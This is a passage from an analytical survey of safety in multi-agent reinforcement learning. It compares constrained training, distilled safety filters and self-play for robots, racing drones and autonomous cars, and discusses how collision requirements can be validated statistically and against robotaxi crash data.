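Suppose one policy takes 6 seconds with an overlap of 0.1 metres, another takes 8 seconds with 0.05 metres of clearance, and a third takes 10 seconds with 0.2 metres of clearance. At z = 7, the three maxima are 0.1, 1 and 3, so no policy qualifies. At z = 8, the second policy qualifies. The first never qualifies at any z, because the formula takes a maximum instead of a sum, so a shorter time can't offset an overlap. But the algorithm has to estimate H from sampled runs, so it can miss a collision that didn't occur in them.

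For teams, the standard constrained algorithms are MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, both introduced by Gu, Kuba and colleagues and described in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026). MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, λ, to MAPPO, a common multi-agent algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. It scores an action by how much more reward it brought than expected, minus λ times how much more cost it brought than expected.

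In MACPO, the agents update their policies one at a time. Each agent looks for the small change that raises the reward most while keeping the team's estimated collision rate within a limit. If the team is 0.01 collisions per run below its limit and two agents independently make changes that each add 0.008, the team ends up over the limit. In MACPO, the second agent accounts for the first one's change and can add only 0.002. If no change would keep the team within the limit, the agent takes a step that only reduces the collision rate. In theory, the procedure bounds the collision rate, but the practical version relies on samples and approximations and can't guarantee that any particular run is safe.

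### Dividing the blame

Suppose three robots push a package towards a goal and the package hits an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, a robot that was pushing in a sensible direction learns not to. SafeDiSTL divides the penalty among the robots according to each one's influence, much as CARGO does for merging cars.

The method states the constraint in signal temporal logic and penalizes each run by its deepest violation. If the package is 2 cm too close to an obstacle at one step, 5 cm at the next and 3 cm after that, the steps receive penalties of 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the deepest violation, 5. The algorithm uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how much a small change in each robot's action would have changed the safety margin. If these sensitivities are 3, 1 and 1 at some step, the algorithm assigns the robots 60%, 20% and 20% of that step's penalty. The calculation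 ignores the direction of the influence, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushes it closer.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on the package task, in which the package had to stay at least 2 cm from every obstacle. The table also includes a version of their method that splits the cost equally among the robots.

| Obstacles | Method | Reached the goal | Kept the clearance | Did both |
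| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 1 | Equal shares | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| 3 | MAPPO (no constraint) | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | Equal shares | 1.7% | 70.8% | 0.6% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

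With one obstacle, splitting the cost among the robots by influence raised the share of safe deliveries from 5.6% to 35.6%, but the package still came too close to the obstacle in 18% of runs. With three obstacles, it came too close in 83% of runs. That was far more often than with equal shares, although the robots with equal shares hardly ever delivered anything. MACPO did so badly at both delivery and safety that its settings may not have suited the task.

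The constraints in the other two tasks did not involve collisions. In the first, four agents had to move through narrow openings while staying close enough to communicate. MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the team connected in about 57% of episodes, SafeDiSTL in 55% and MACPO in 31%. SafeDiSTL had the highest rate of both staying connected and reaching the destination, at 44% of episodes compared with 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

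In the second, agents controlled how many vehicles could enter a city centre, and the constraint limited congestion. The table compares each method with unconstrained MAPPO.

| Method | Completed trips | Time over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MACPO | 48% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 43% | 0.9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71% | 0.3% |
| Equal shares | 79% | 0.5% |

SafeDiSTL completed far more trips than the older algorithms at a similar level of congestion, but so did the version that split the cost equally. Dividing the cost by influence therefore can't explain the gain in this task. The gain probably came from basing the cost on the worst moment of a run instead of every bad step, because an equal-shares version that counted every bad step completed only 39% of the trips.

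### What a filter hides from the learner

A safety filter prevents collisions much more reliably than these budgets do. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train robots behind a central filter and then try to do without it. For 20 agents, their filter needs 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time between commands, and it has to know every agent's position and proposed action. The policy alone needs 0.6 milliseconds per agent, whatever the size of the team. (A filter that gives each robot half of every constraint would also avoid the central computation, but the study doesn't include one.)

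Simply switching the filter off doesn't work. Suppose a robot is 17.5 cm from an obstacle, and the filter uses the study's values of a 7.5 cm margin and α = 3. The barrier function is then 0.1 metres, so the filter limits the robot's approach to 0.3 m/s. The robot moves at 0.3 m/s whether the policy proposes 0.3, 1 or 2 m/s, so nothing in the training data shows that 2 m/s is dangerous. Without the filter, a robot at that speed would hit the obstacle in less than a tenth of a second.

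Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, is especially vulnerable to this. It estimates the value of any action the policy might propose and moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, including unsafe actions that the filter has always corrected. On a task with three agents and four obstacles, policies it trained with the filter crashed in 98.3% of episodes when run without the filter. The filter also keeps the agents out of near-collisions, so they never learn to get out of one.

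Gadipudi and colleagues solve the first problem with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that evaluates only actions in the recorded data. They record what the robots did after the filter's correction. The policy learns to imitate those actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out better than expected. In the example, it would learn from the 0.3 m/s the robot drove and ignore the 2 m/s it had proposed.

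To solve the second problem, the researchers generate near-collisions on the computer. They place agents within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another agent, heading towards it, and use the filter to compute the right command. The policy learns to copy that command. No agent carries out these commands, so the extra training can't cause a crash. The researchers call this step distillation.

### From training error to collision risk

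Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that the more accurately the policy copies the filter, the less it can exceed the filter's limit on approach speed afterwards. The main proof covers agents that can change velocity instantly. Let ν be the speed by which the policy exceeds the limit. If the filter allows an approach at 0.3 m/s and the policy approaches at 0.35 m/s, ν is 0.05 m/s. For an obstacle, ν is at most the difference between the policy's command and a command that satisfies the filter. For two agents, it is at most √2 times that difference.

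If the agents start in the safe set and ν never exceeds some value ν̄, the barrier function h never falls below −ν̄/α. When h reaches that value, the filter would require the agent to retreat at speed ν̄, so a policy that misses this requirement by at most ν̄ is no longer approaching. Small errors therefore don't add up over a long run. A collision requires h to fall below −ρ, where ρ is the safety margin, so none can happen if ν̄ is less than αρ. With the study's values, this means the policy must exceed the limit by less than 0.225 m/s near an obstacle and less than 0.6 m/s near another agent.

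Training controls the average error and not the largest one, so the final result is a probability. For each obstacle or pair of agents,

P(collision at a given step) ≤ C · E[ν²] / (αρ)²,

where E[ν²] is the average of ν² over the practice states. C measures how well those states cover what happens in use. If agents get into some kind of situation three times as often in use as in practice, C must be at least 3.

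The bound is loose. In tests with five agents, the typical size of ν was about 0.05 m/s and C for obstacles was at most 0.83, so the formula limits the risk from each obstacle to about 4% per step. A run can last 1,000 steps, and the proof adds up the risk over all of them. The resulting limit is about 41, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Collisions actually occurred in 0.7% of episodes. The paper's statement that the training loss "certifies the safety" of the policy is therefore too strong. However, the theory identifies the error that matters, and across 21 policies a lower training loss usually went with fewer collisions.

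When agents need time to accelerate, errors from discrete time steps can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers relied on measurements for these agents.

### Flying without the filter

The table shows collisions without the filter when agents could see only their surroundings. CBF-RL, an earlier method, also trains the policy with a filter, but uses penalties so that the policy learns not to need it.

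| Agents and obstacles | Agents can change velocity | Collisions, distillation | Collisions, CBF-RL | Goals reached, distillation | Goals reached, CBF-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 4 | Instantly | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 3 and 2 | Instantly | 0% | 5.7% | 100% | 37.7% |
| 3 and 4 | Instantly | 0% | 4.7% | 95.4% | 0% |
| 1 and 4 | Gradually | 0% | 2.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 3 and 2 | Gradually | 0% | 22.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
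| 3 and 4 | Gradually | 0% | 44.0% | 93.4% | 11.4% |

Each row covers 300 episodes, for a total of 1,800 without a collision. That is too few to rule out rare crashes, and a third of the episodes had only one agent. CBF-RL is also a weak baseline in the crowded scenes. With three agents and four obstacles, it reached at most 13% of its goals even with the filter on.

Agents that could see the whole scene collided in 7 to 8% of episodes with three agents and four obstacles. The researchers conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two groups of agents also used different kinds of neural network. When the researchers gave the local-sensing agents' network an unlimited view, it had no collisions on this task either, so the type of network is a more likely explanation.

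A policy trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starting positions and destinations, the collision rate stayed below 1% up to 16 agents and reached 3.3% at 20. A harder test, in which 16 agents each had to cross a circle to the opposite side, shows which parts of the method mattered.

| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
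| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft actor-critic only | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

The agents learned to avoid collisions mostly by copying the filter at artificial near-collisions. Reinforcement learning helped them reach their goals but made them less safe in larger teams. When the researchers reduced the weight on distillation to a fifth, agents in teams of three reached more goals and still didn't collide, but collisions among 16 agents rose from 7% to 36%. Testing only on the training task would not have revealed this increase.

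The researchers also flew the policies on small Crazyflie drones, using cameras in the room to track their positions. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow gap between obstacles, and the policy steered them into each other.

### Learning from other drivers

Self-play uses no filter. The largest example is the driving system Gigaflow. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent received randomly chosen priorities, so some drove cautiously while others ran red lights or occasionally drove against the traffic. Agents could not see each other's priorities or destinations, so they had to be ready for any of these behaviours.

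The network soon learned very little from ordinary driving, so the training algorithm discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This applies Liu and Feng's idea of concentrating on critical events. In one test, where several lanes merged into one, the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

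In simulation, the finished policy drove 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But the researchers set every simulated driver to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances to the cars' motion and let the cars adjust their controls more often than in training. The simulation also largely left out the problem of recognising other road users. The figure shows how well cautious copies of one policy avoid incidents with each other, and it can't be compared directly with human driving.

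The results look different in tests with other kinds of traffic. In 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded driving, the policy had 187 collisions. The researchers examined all of them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the car's fault. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so that is still at least one avoidable collision per 900 km or so. This isn't a fair estimate for everyday driving either, because the scenarios include merges and difficult turns, and the simulated drivers sometimes behaved strangely.

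*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, from the same month, gave a less optimistic assessment of learned drivers in general, describing the best at the time as far below human reliability.

More varied training reduces collisions up to a point. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. With 10 training maps, the learned car caused a collision in 42.8% of tests. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. It was 3.8% with 50,000, so the last increase brought no clear benefit. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to training on 100 maps cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%.

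Practice with other agents can also teach reactions that recordings of good driving rarely contain. In one example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained by self-play slowed down behind a braking car and then steered round it. A policy trained only to imitate recorded driving failed to do so, because the recordings contained too few such situations.

### Private rules of the road

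Agents that train together can avoid collisions by following conventions that nobody else knows. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. Both cars used the learned policy, and they never collided. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rule. Hiding the stop line from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter. Human drivers would expect the car on the side road to wait. The researchers had not rewarded the cars for obeying the stop line, so the result reflects a gap in the training as well as a limit of self-play.

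In the same study, safety depended heavily on cooperation. Cars whose randomly chosen collision penalty fell in the lowest tenth of its range were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to prevent a collision with a careless one. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that policies trained by self-play can drift from human behaviour and become unable to coordinate safely with people.

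### Racing drones

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent private conventions by varying the opponents. A drone learned to race against up to three others. In three quarters of training rounds, the opponents were earlier versions of the same policy. In the rest, they came from a fixed "league" of 20 policies, including four that had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones.

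The study also trained groups of four drones that always raced one another. Drones in the same group almost never collided, because each had settled on its own line through the course. When a policy from such a group raced against copies of itself, the drones completed about 60% of the race on average. Drones with league training completed about 90% under the same conditions.

The researchers raced copies of each policy against one another in simulation, with one to eight drones. Averaged over these group sizes, league-trained drones crashed in 23.3% of cases, compared with 78.0% for drones trained alone. In another simulated contest against mixed opponents, the league-trained drones averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, only 0.03 seconds longer than the drones trained alone. They were less safe in larger groups, and with eight drones they completed 56% of the race on average.

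The policy then flew real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, at up to 22 m/s. In five one-on-one races, the learned drone always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races against three learned drones, he averaged 58% and the learned drones averaged 92%. He usually fell behind, took more risks to catch up, and often crashed into a gate as a result. His drone made contact with a learned drone once in the nine races. This is a very small number of races, and cameras around the arena gave the learned drones the exact position of every competitor.

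### Experience or hard constraints?

Geles and colleagues conclude that the way to safe coexistence lies in the demands of interaction, "not in isolated safety constraints". Their strongest evidence is that the drones learned to anticipate their opponents' movements. When the researchers mapped the values the network gave to different positions, the low values extended ahead of each opponent, along the path it was about to fly. A filter that reacts only when two vehicles are close can't plan an overtaking manoeuvre. The results of Layered Safe MARL also suggest that agents need to learn to avoid situations that are hard for a filter to resolve.

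But the racing study doesn't test whether experience can replace constraints, because none of its drones had a safety filter. The drones that crashed in 78% of cases had trained alone and could not see their opponents, so almost any training with others should have lowered that rate.

The drones learned safety both from interaction and from two penalties in their reward, one for flying within 20 cm of an opponent and another for hitting one. At 20 m/s, the collision penalty was about 1.2 points, while the drone earned a point for every metre of progress towards the next gate. Most collisions also ended the run, so the drone usually lost more points from missed progress than from the penalty. Raising the penalties made the drones safer and slower. A racing team may reasonably accept more crashes for a faster lap, but a delivery company has to meet a limit on crashes that someone else sets.

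The case for hard constraints is strongest where crashes must be extremely rare, because a learner then hardly ever experiences the crashes it must avoid. This is the core of the variance argument from 2016. A filter also works in situations that never came up in training, as long as its model is right. Sisask and colleagues want to put their policy on real roads in Tartu, Estonia. They propose longer training and larger networks, but also explicit guidance on the traffic rules that their cars failed to learn.

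The choice also depends on how much computation a check needs. Removing the filter saves Gadipudi and colleagues a lot of computation with 20 agents, but their central filter takes only 0.3 milliseconds with three. In the flight where two drones touched, there were three drones, and commands were sent every 100 milliseconds. Leaving the filter on would have used 0.3% of that interval and would probably have kept the two drones apart.

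## How could anyone show that the requirement is met?

The most direct way to test a collision requirement is to let the agents run and count their crashes. This works for a simulated car that crashes in one episode out of seven, but it works badly for a real car that should go a billion hours between fatal crashes, because a tester would almost never see one.

### A billion hours of driving

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the figure of a billion hours to argue for RSS. They put a human driver's risk of a fatal accident at 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. The robotaxi company Waymo drives a little over 4 million miles a week, so its fleet would need about 144 years to drive that far.

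Even 30 billion miles without a death would leave doubt. If a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, the chance that it gets through n hours without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

A car that exactly meets the target has a 37% chance of a clean record over a billion hours, and a car twice as dangerous still has a 14% chance.

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with that confidence that the death rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, the cars would have to drive three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a death.

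Software changes make this harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count of miles has to start again after every change, because a new line of planning code could introduce a new kind of failure. They are right statistically, since the earlier miles are a sample of how the old software drove. A developer may have good reason to think that a change to the parking routine does not affect motorway driving, but that reason comes from inspecting the code, not from the miles driven.

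Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object to counting easy miles as evidence of safety, since a car can drive a long way on empty roads without meeting anyone. Some companies instead count "disengagements", the moments when a human safety driver takes over from the software. Disengagements are more frequent than crashes, but they predict crashes only if the two have similar causes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that they do in rare and difficult situations.

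They are more optimistic about sensors, because engineers can test those on recorded data. Suppose a car has two sensor systems that fail independently, each at most once in 32,000 hours. Both then fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without a failure would be enough to check each system, which is close to the paper's estimate of 10⁵ hours. This calculation depends on independence, but thick fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner together. If one failure in a hundred affects both systems, they fail together about 300 times as often as the target allows.

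### 1,800 episodes without a collision

When Gadipudi and colleagues removed the safety filter from their trained agents, they recorded no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 3/1,800, or one collision in 600 episodes. If an operator ran 10,000 such episodes a day, 16 daily collisions would be consistent with this result.

The bound assumes the episodes are independent and alike, but these came from six settings with 300 episodes each. For any one setting, the bound is only one in 100. The pooled figure is therefore too optimistic for an operator who always has three agents among four obstacles, the most crowded of the settings. The bound also applies only to the networks the researchers tested. Retraining from a different random start produces a different policy, which needs its own test.

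A laboratory could easily run a billion episodes in simulation. If none ended in a collision, it could put an upper bound of about three in a billion on the probability of a collision per episode, but that bound would apply to the simulator and might not hold for real vehicles or robots.

### Why a validated simulator can mislead

Suppose engineers run a driving policy in a simulator and on real roads, and the two accident rates agree to within 10⁻⁹. They then switch to a new policy that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The old policy never made this manoeuvre, so nobody checked how the simulated drivers react to it. If the simulated drivers calmly drive on, the simulator will show no increase in accidents, although the real rate has risen by ten times the tolerance.

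Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator for one policy doesn't validate it for another. They conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. The problem is worse for a policy trained in the simulator, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward there, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

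The way simulated pedestrians behave matters even in a small experiment. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car together with 12 pedestrians, who learned when to cross and when to wait. They trained another car among scripted pedestrians who never waited. The table shows how often each car hit someone in 500 episodes with each kind of pedestrian.

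| Car trained among | Tested among scripted pedestrians | Tested among learning pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted pedestrians | 20% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

Both cars look safer among the learning pedestrians, who wait when a car approaches fast. Aryan and colleagues report that training together cut collisions by 30%, from 20% to 14%. They add that the reduction holds even if the other car also drives among learning pedestrians, but their figures for that comparison are 16% and 14%, a reduction of only an eighth. With 500 episodes, a rate of 14% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the difference between 16% and 14% could easily be chance.

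### What a proof assumes

A proof avoids the problem of rare events because it covers every possible run, including those that nobody would see in a billion hours. But it covers only runs of a mathematical model. The guarantees for shields, safety filters and RSS differ in detail, but in general they need some version of these assumptions:

- The vehicles move as the model predicts.
- Each agent's measurements are accurate, or wrong by no more than a known margin.
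- Messages arrive in time, if the method relies on them.
- The other agents keep to the rules or limits that the proof sets for them.

Many simulators and safety filters use the kinematic bicycle model, in which a car always goes where its wheels point and never skids. Aryan and colleagues' car has a wheelbase of 2.5 metres, can turn its wheels by 0.52 radians (30 degrees) and has a top speed of 8.33 m/s. At full lock, the model puts it on a circle with a radius of

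2.5 / tan(0.52) ≈ 4.4 metres.

At top speed, this turn requires a sideways acceleration of 8.33²/4.4 ≈ 16 m/s², or about 1.6 times gravity. Ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide roughly 1 times gravity, so a proof based on this model could depend on a swerve that an ordinary car could not make.

### Small cars with late messages

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a shield based on the same kind of model on real hardware. They trained policies in the CARLA simulator and ran them, without further training, on cars a tenth of full size. The policy picks a manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes, and a control barrier function checks it. For a car with another directly ahead, the barrier function is

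h = gap − c·v − Δ,

where v is the car's own speed, c is an allowance in seconds and Δ is a fixed minimum distance.

The cars broadcast their positions, speeds and intentions ten times a second, and the researchers delayed the messages by up to 0.3 seconds. At 1 m/s, the target speed in the simulator, a car travels 30 centimetres in that time. If the car ahead stops just after sending a message, the real gap can be 30 centimetres smaller than the calculated gap. Adding 0.3 seconds to c would allow for this error. For a full-size car at 30 m/s, the same allowance adds 9 metres to the following distance.

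The researchers used a three-lane track and a two-lane oval. The numbers of collisions were the same on both.

| Version | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Time on the three-lane track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shield and messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34–36 s |
| Messages, no shield | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32–33 s |
| Shield, no messages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 37–39 s |

The cars in the last row collided even with the shield switched on, which shows why the assumptions matter. Without messages, a car has only its own sensors, and the shield can't allow for a vehicle that they miss. The shield also made corrections more often without messages, at 18.7% of steps compared with 11.4%. Most corrections came when a message was late, when the car ahead had braked but its latest message didn't yet show it, or when a car had estimated its lane wrongly.

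The simulated results lead to the same conclusion. In 50 episodes, there were no collisions with the full system, 42 without the shield, and 28 with what Smith and colleagues describe as the shield alone. They still write that the shield "provides safety guarantee for each individual agent", but the simulations support that claim only when the agents also share good information.

The hardware test is also very small. Smith and colleagues give one collision count for each combination of track and obstacles. If each count comes from a single run, the full system completed six runs without a collision. A system that crashed in 39% of runs would still complete six runs without a collision about one time in 20.

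### False measurements

Measurement errors can also be deliberate. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked trained teams by slightly altering what some of the agents observed. At each step, the attack first looks for the actions by those agents that would most damage safety, assuming their teammates respond as helpfully as they can. It then searches for small changes to those agents' observations that make their policies produce those actions.

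The main test used a simulated pair of robot hands controlled by six agents. The safety cost rose by 1 at each step when a certain finger bent beyond its permitted range. The table shows the average cost per episode when the researchers altered three agents' observations.

| Training algorithm | No interference | Random noise | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
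| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

Adding random noise is a common way to test robustness, but it can miss failures. The MAPPO-Lagrangian team appeared perfectly safe under random noise, yet the attack caused about 21 violations per episode with changes no larger than the noise. The MACPO team was fragile even under random noise, which did almost as much harm as the attack.

An operator who watched only the reward would have missed the attack, because the MAPPO-Lagrangian team earned 626.6 under attack, slightly more than its usual 618.7. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the safety cost that the agents predict with the actual cost.

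They also prove an upper limit on the extra cost in a single step. The limit is proportional to the size of the false readings and to the square of the number of agents affected, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. The measured cost rose much more slowly, from 8.3 with one agent to 21.4 with three.

These results are weak evidence about how often cars would collide under attack. The study includes a driving task, with six vehicles at a junction without traffic lights, but only to compare versions of the attack. The attacker also needs full access to the trained networks. The results do show that a team can stay within its cost limit in normal tests and exceed it when the observations are slightly wrong. A shield would not help if it relied on the same false readings.

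Sharing information can spread such errors. In Wang, Wang and Aouf's *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the cars exchange camera observations as they approach a junction. This improves their decisions in normal conditions, but a false observation from one car can mislead all the cars that use it. The messages that made Smith and colleagues' cars safer would carry the same risk.

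### Pedestrians who don't use the crossing

A proof can't guarantee that pedestrians will follow the rules. In Aryan and colleagues' simulation, each pedestrian has a tendency to jaywalk that the car can't observe. The car that trained with pedestrians who were also learning reached its goal in 78% of episodes, hit someone in 14%, and ran out of time in the remaining 8%.

Jaywalkers made 13% of the crossings but were involved in 62% of the collisions. The car averaged 8.1 m/s, close to its top speed, when a jaywalker was within 3 metres, and 5.4 m/s when someone on a marked crossing was equally near. It had apparently learned to slow down where people usually cross.

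Jaywalking can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers removed it, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. People who would have jaywalked must have used the marked crossings instead, where the car evidently still hit many of them. The rate rose sharply, to 28%, only when half of all crossings were jaywalking.

Aryan and colleagues don't present the 14% as an absolute guarantee of safety, and they expect a real car to need additional protection, such as control barrier functions. A filter would help on the marked crossings, but it would need its own assumption about jaywalkers. A car at 8.1 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² takes about 5.5 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. To stop for someone who steps out 3 metres ahead, it would have to be driving at 6 m/s or less. The filter would have to slow the car near every pedestrian who might step out, or it couldn't protect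 all of them.

### Crash rates of robotaxis

Driverless taxis have covered enough miles for crash counts to be informative. Waymo publishes comparisons between its fleet and human drivers on surface streets (ordinary roads, not freeways) in the cities where it operates. According to the news site EVwire, these comparisons cover more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026. Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which we used to calculate the approximate counts and rates in the table.

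| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 50 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 372 | 67 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 862 | 155 | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Three serious crashes instead of 50 is very unlikely to be luck. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. This is still far from showing that the vehicles meet the target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or one death per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, 220 million miles is about 7 million hours, less than 1% of a billion hours.

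Any comparison of crash rates with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. After its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) pointed out that a fair comparison should include only crashes that human drivers would normally report. Comparisons between companies should also account for road type, traffic, weather and hours of operation, because a fleet that avoided snow and difficult junctions would have a lower crash rate without driving any better.

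Waymo also has an interest in the result, so outside studies matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The second figure is very close to Waymo's own. The robotaxis had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's lead author, Eric Teoh, called for better data collection as these cars become more common.

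A small sample can make a fleet look safer or less safe than it is. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo says its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. The national total avoids this problem but combines several years of driving, so it doesn't show how safe the latest software is.

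These figures measure a complete service, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads. They would be evidence about multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) only if the operator said it had trained its cars that way, and even then they wouldn't separate the effect of training from the effects of everything else.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's freeway driving. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Its order covered only California,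 but Waymo paused freeway rides in all 15 of its US cities.

Driving into a construction zone doesn't raise the crash rate unless the car hits something. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, so a crash on one would not have affected it. A regulator that waited for a statistically clear rise in injuries would have acted much later.

### Hit while standing still

Five days after the order, two Waymo cars collided in Phoenix. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, surveillance video shows both cars stopped at an intersection when an oncoming vehicle hit one of them at speed. Waymo told a local station that the impact pushed that Waymo into the next lane, where it struck the other one. ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* (2026) identifies the oncoming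 vehicle as an SUV. Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Police said that speed may have contributed and were still investigating.

If the requirement is that no run contains a collision, this run violated it, and two cars from the same fleet were among those that collided. No shield or filter in either Waymo could have prevented this. A stationary car between other vehicles can't get out of the way, and once the SUV hit it, the car's brakes and steering no longer determined where it went. A proof that the two Waymos would never collide would have to assume that nothing else pushed them together.

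If the requirement is that a car never *causes* a collision, both Waymos appear to have met it. They were stopped at a traffic light, and under RSS a properly stopped car is not responsible when someone drives into it. This assumes the reported account is correct, which the police must establish. Waymo counts crashes "regardless of fault", so this one should still appear in its injury statistics.

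Responsibility is harder to determine in other crashes. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports that the other driver fled after 43 of 88 crashes in four years of police records. Experts suggested that sudden braking by the robotaxis or confusion among other drivers might explain some of these, but Waymo disputed that its cars are more prone to such crashes. Since RSS permits any braking within the assumed limit, a fleet could satisfy the rule against causing collisions and still be in crashes that smoother driving would have avoided. Counting all crashes, rather than only those in which the car was at fault, would reveal this.
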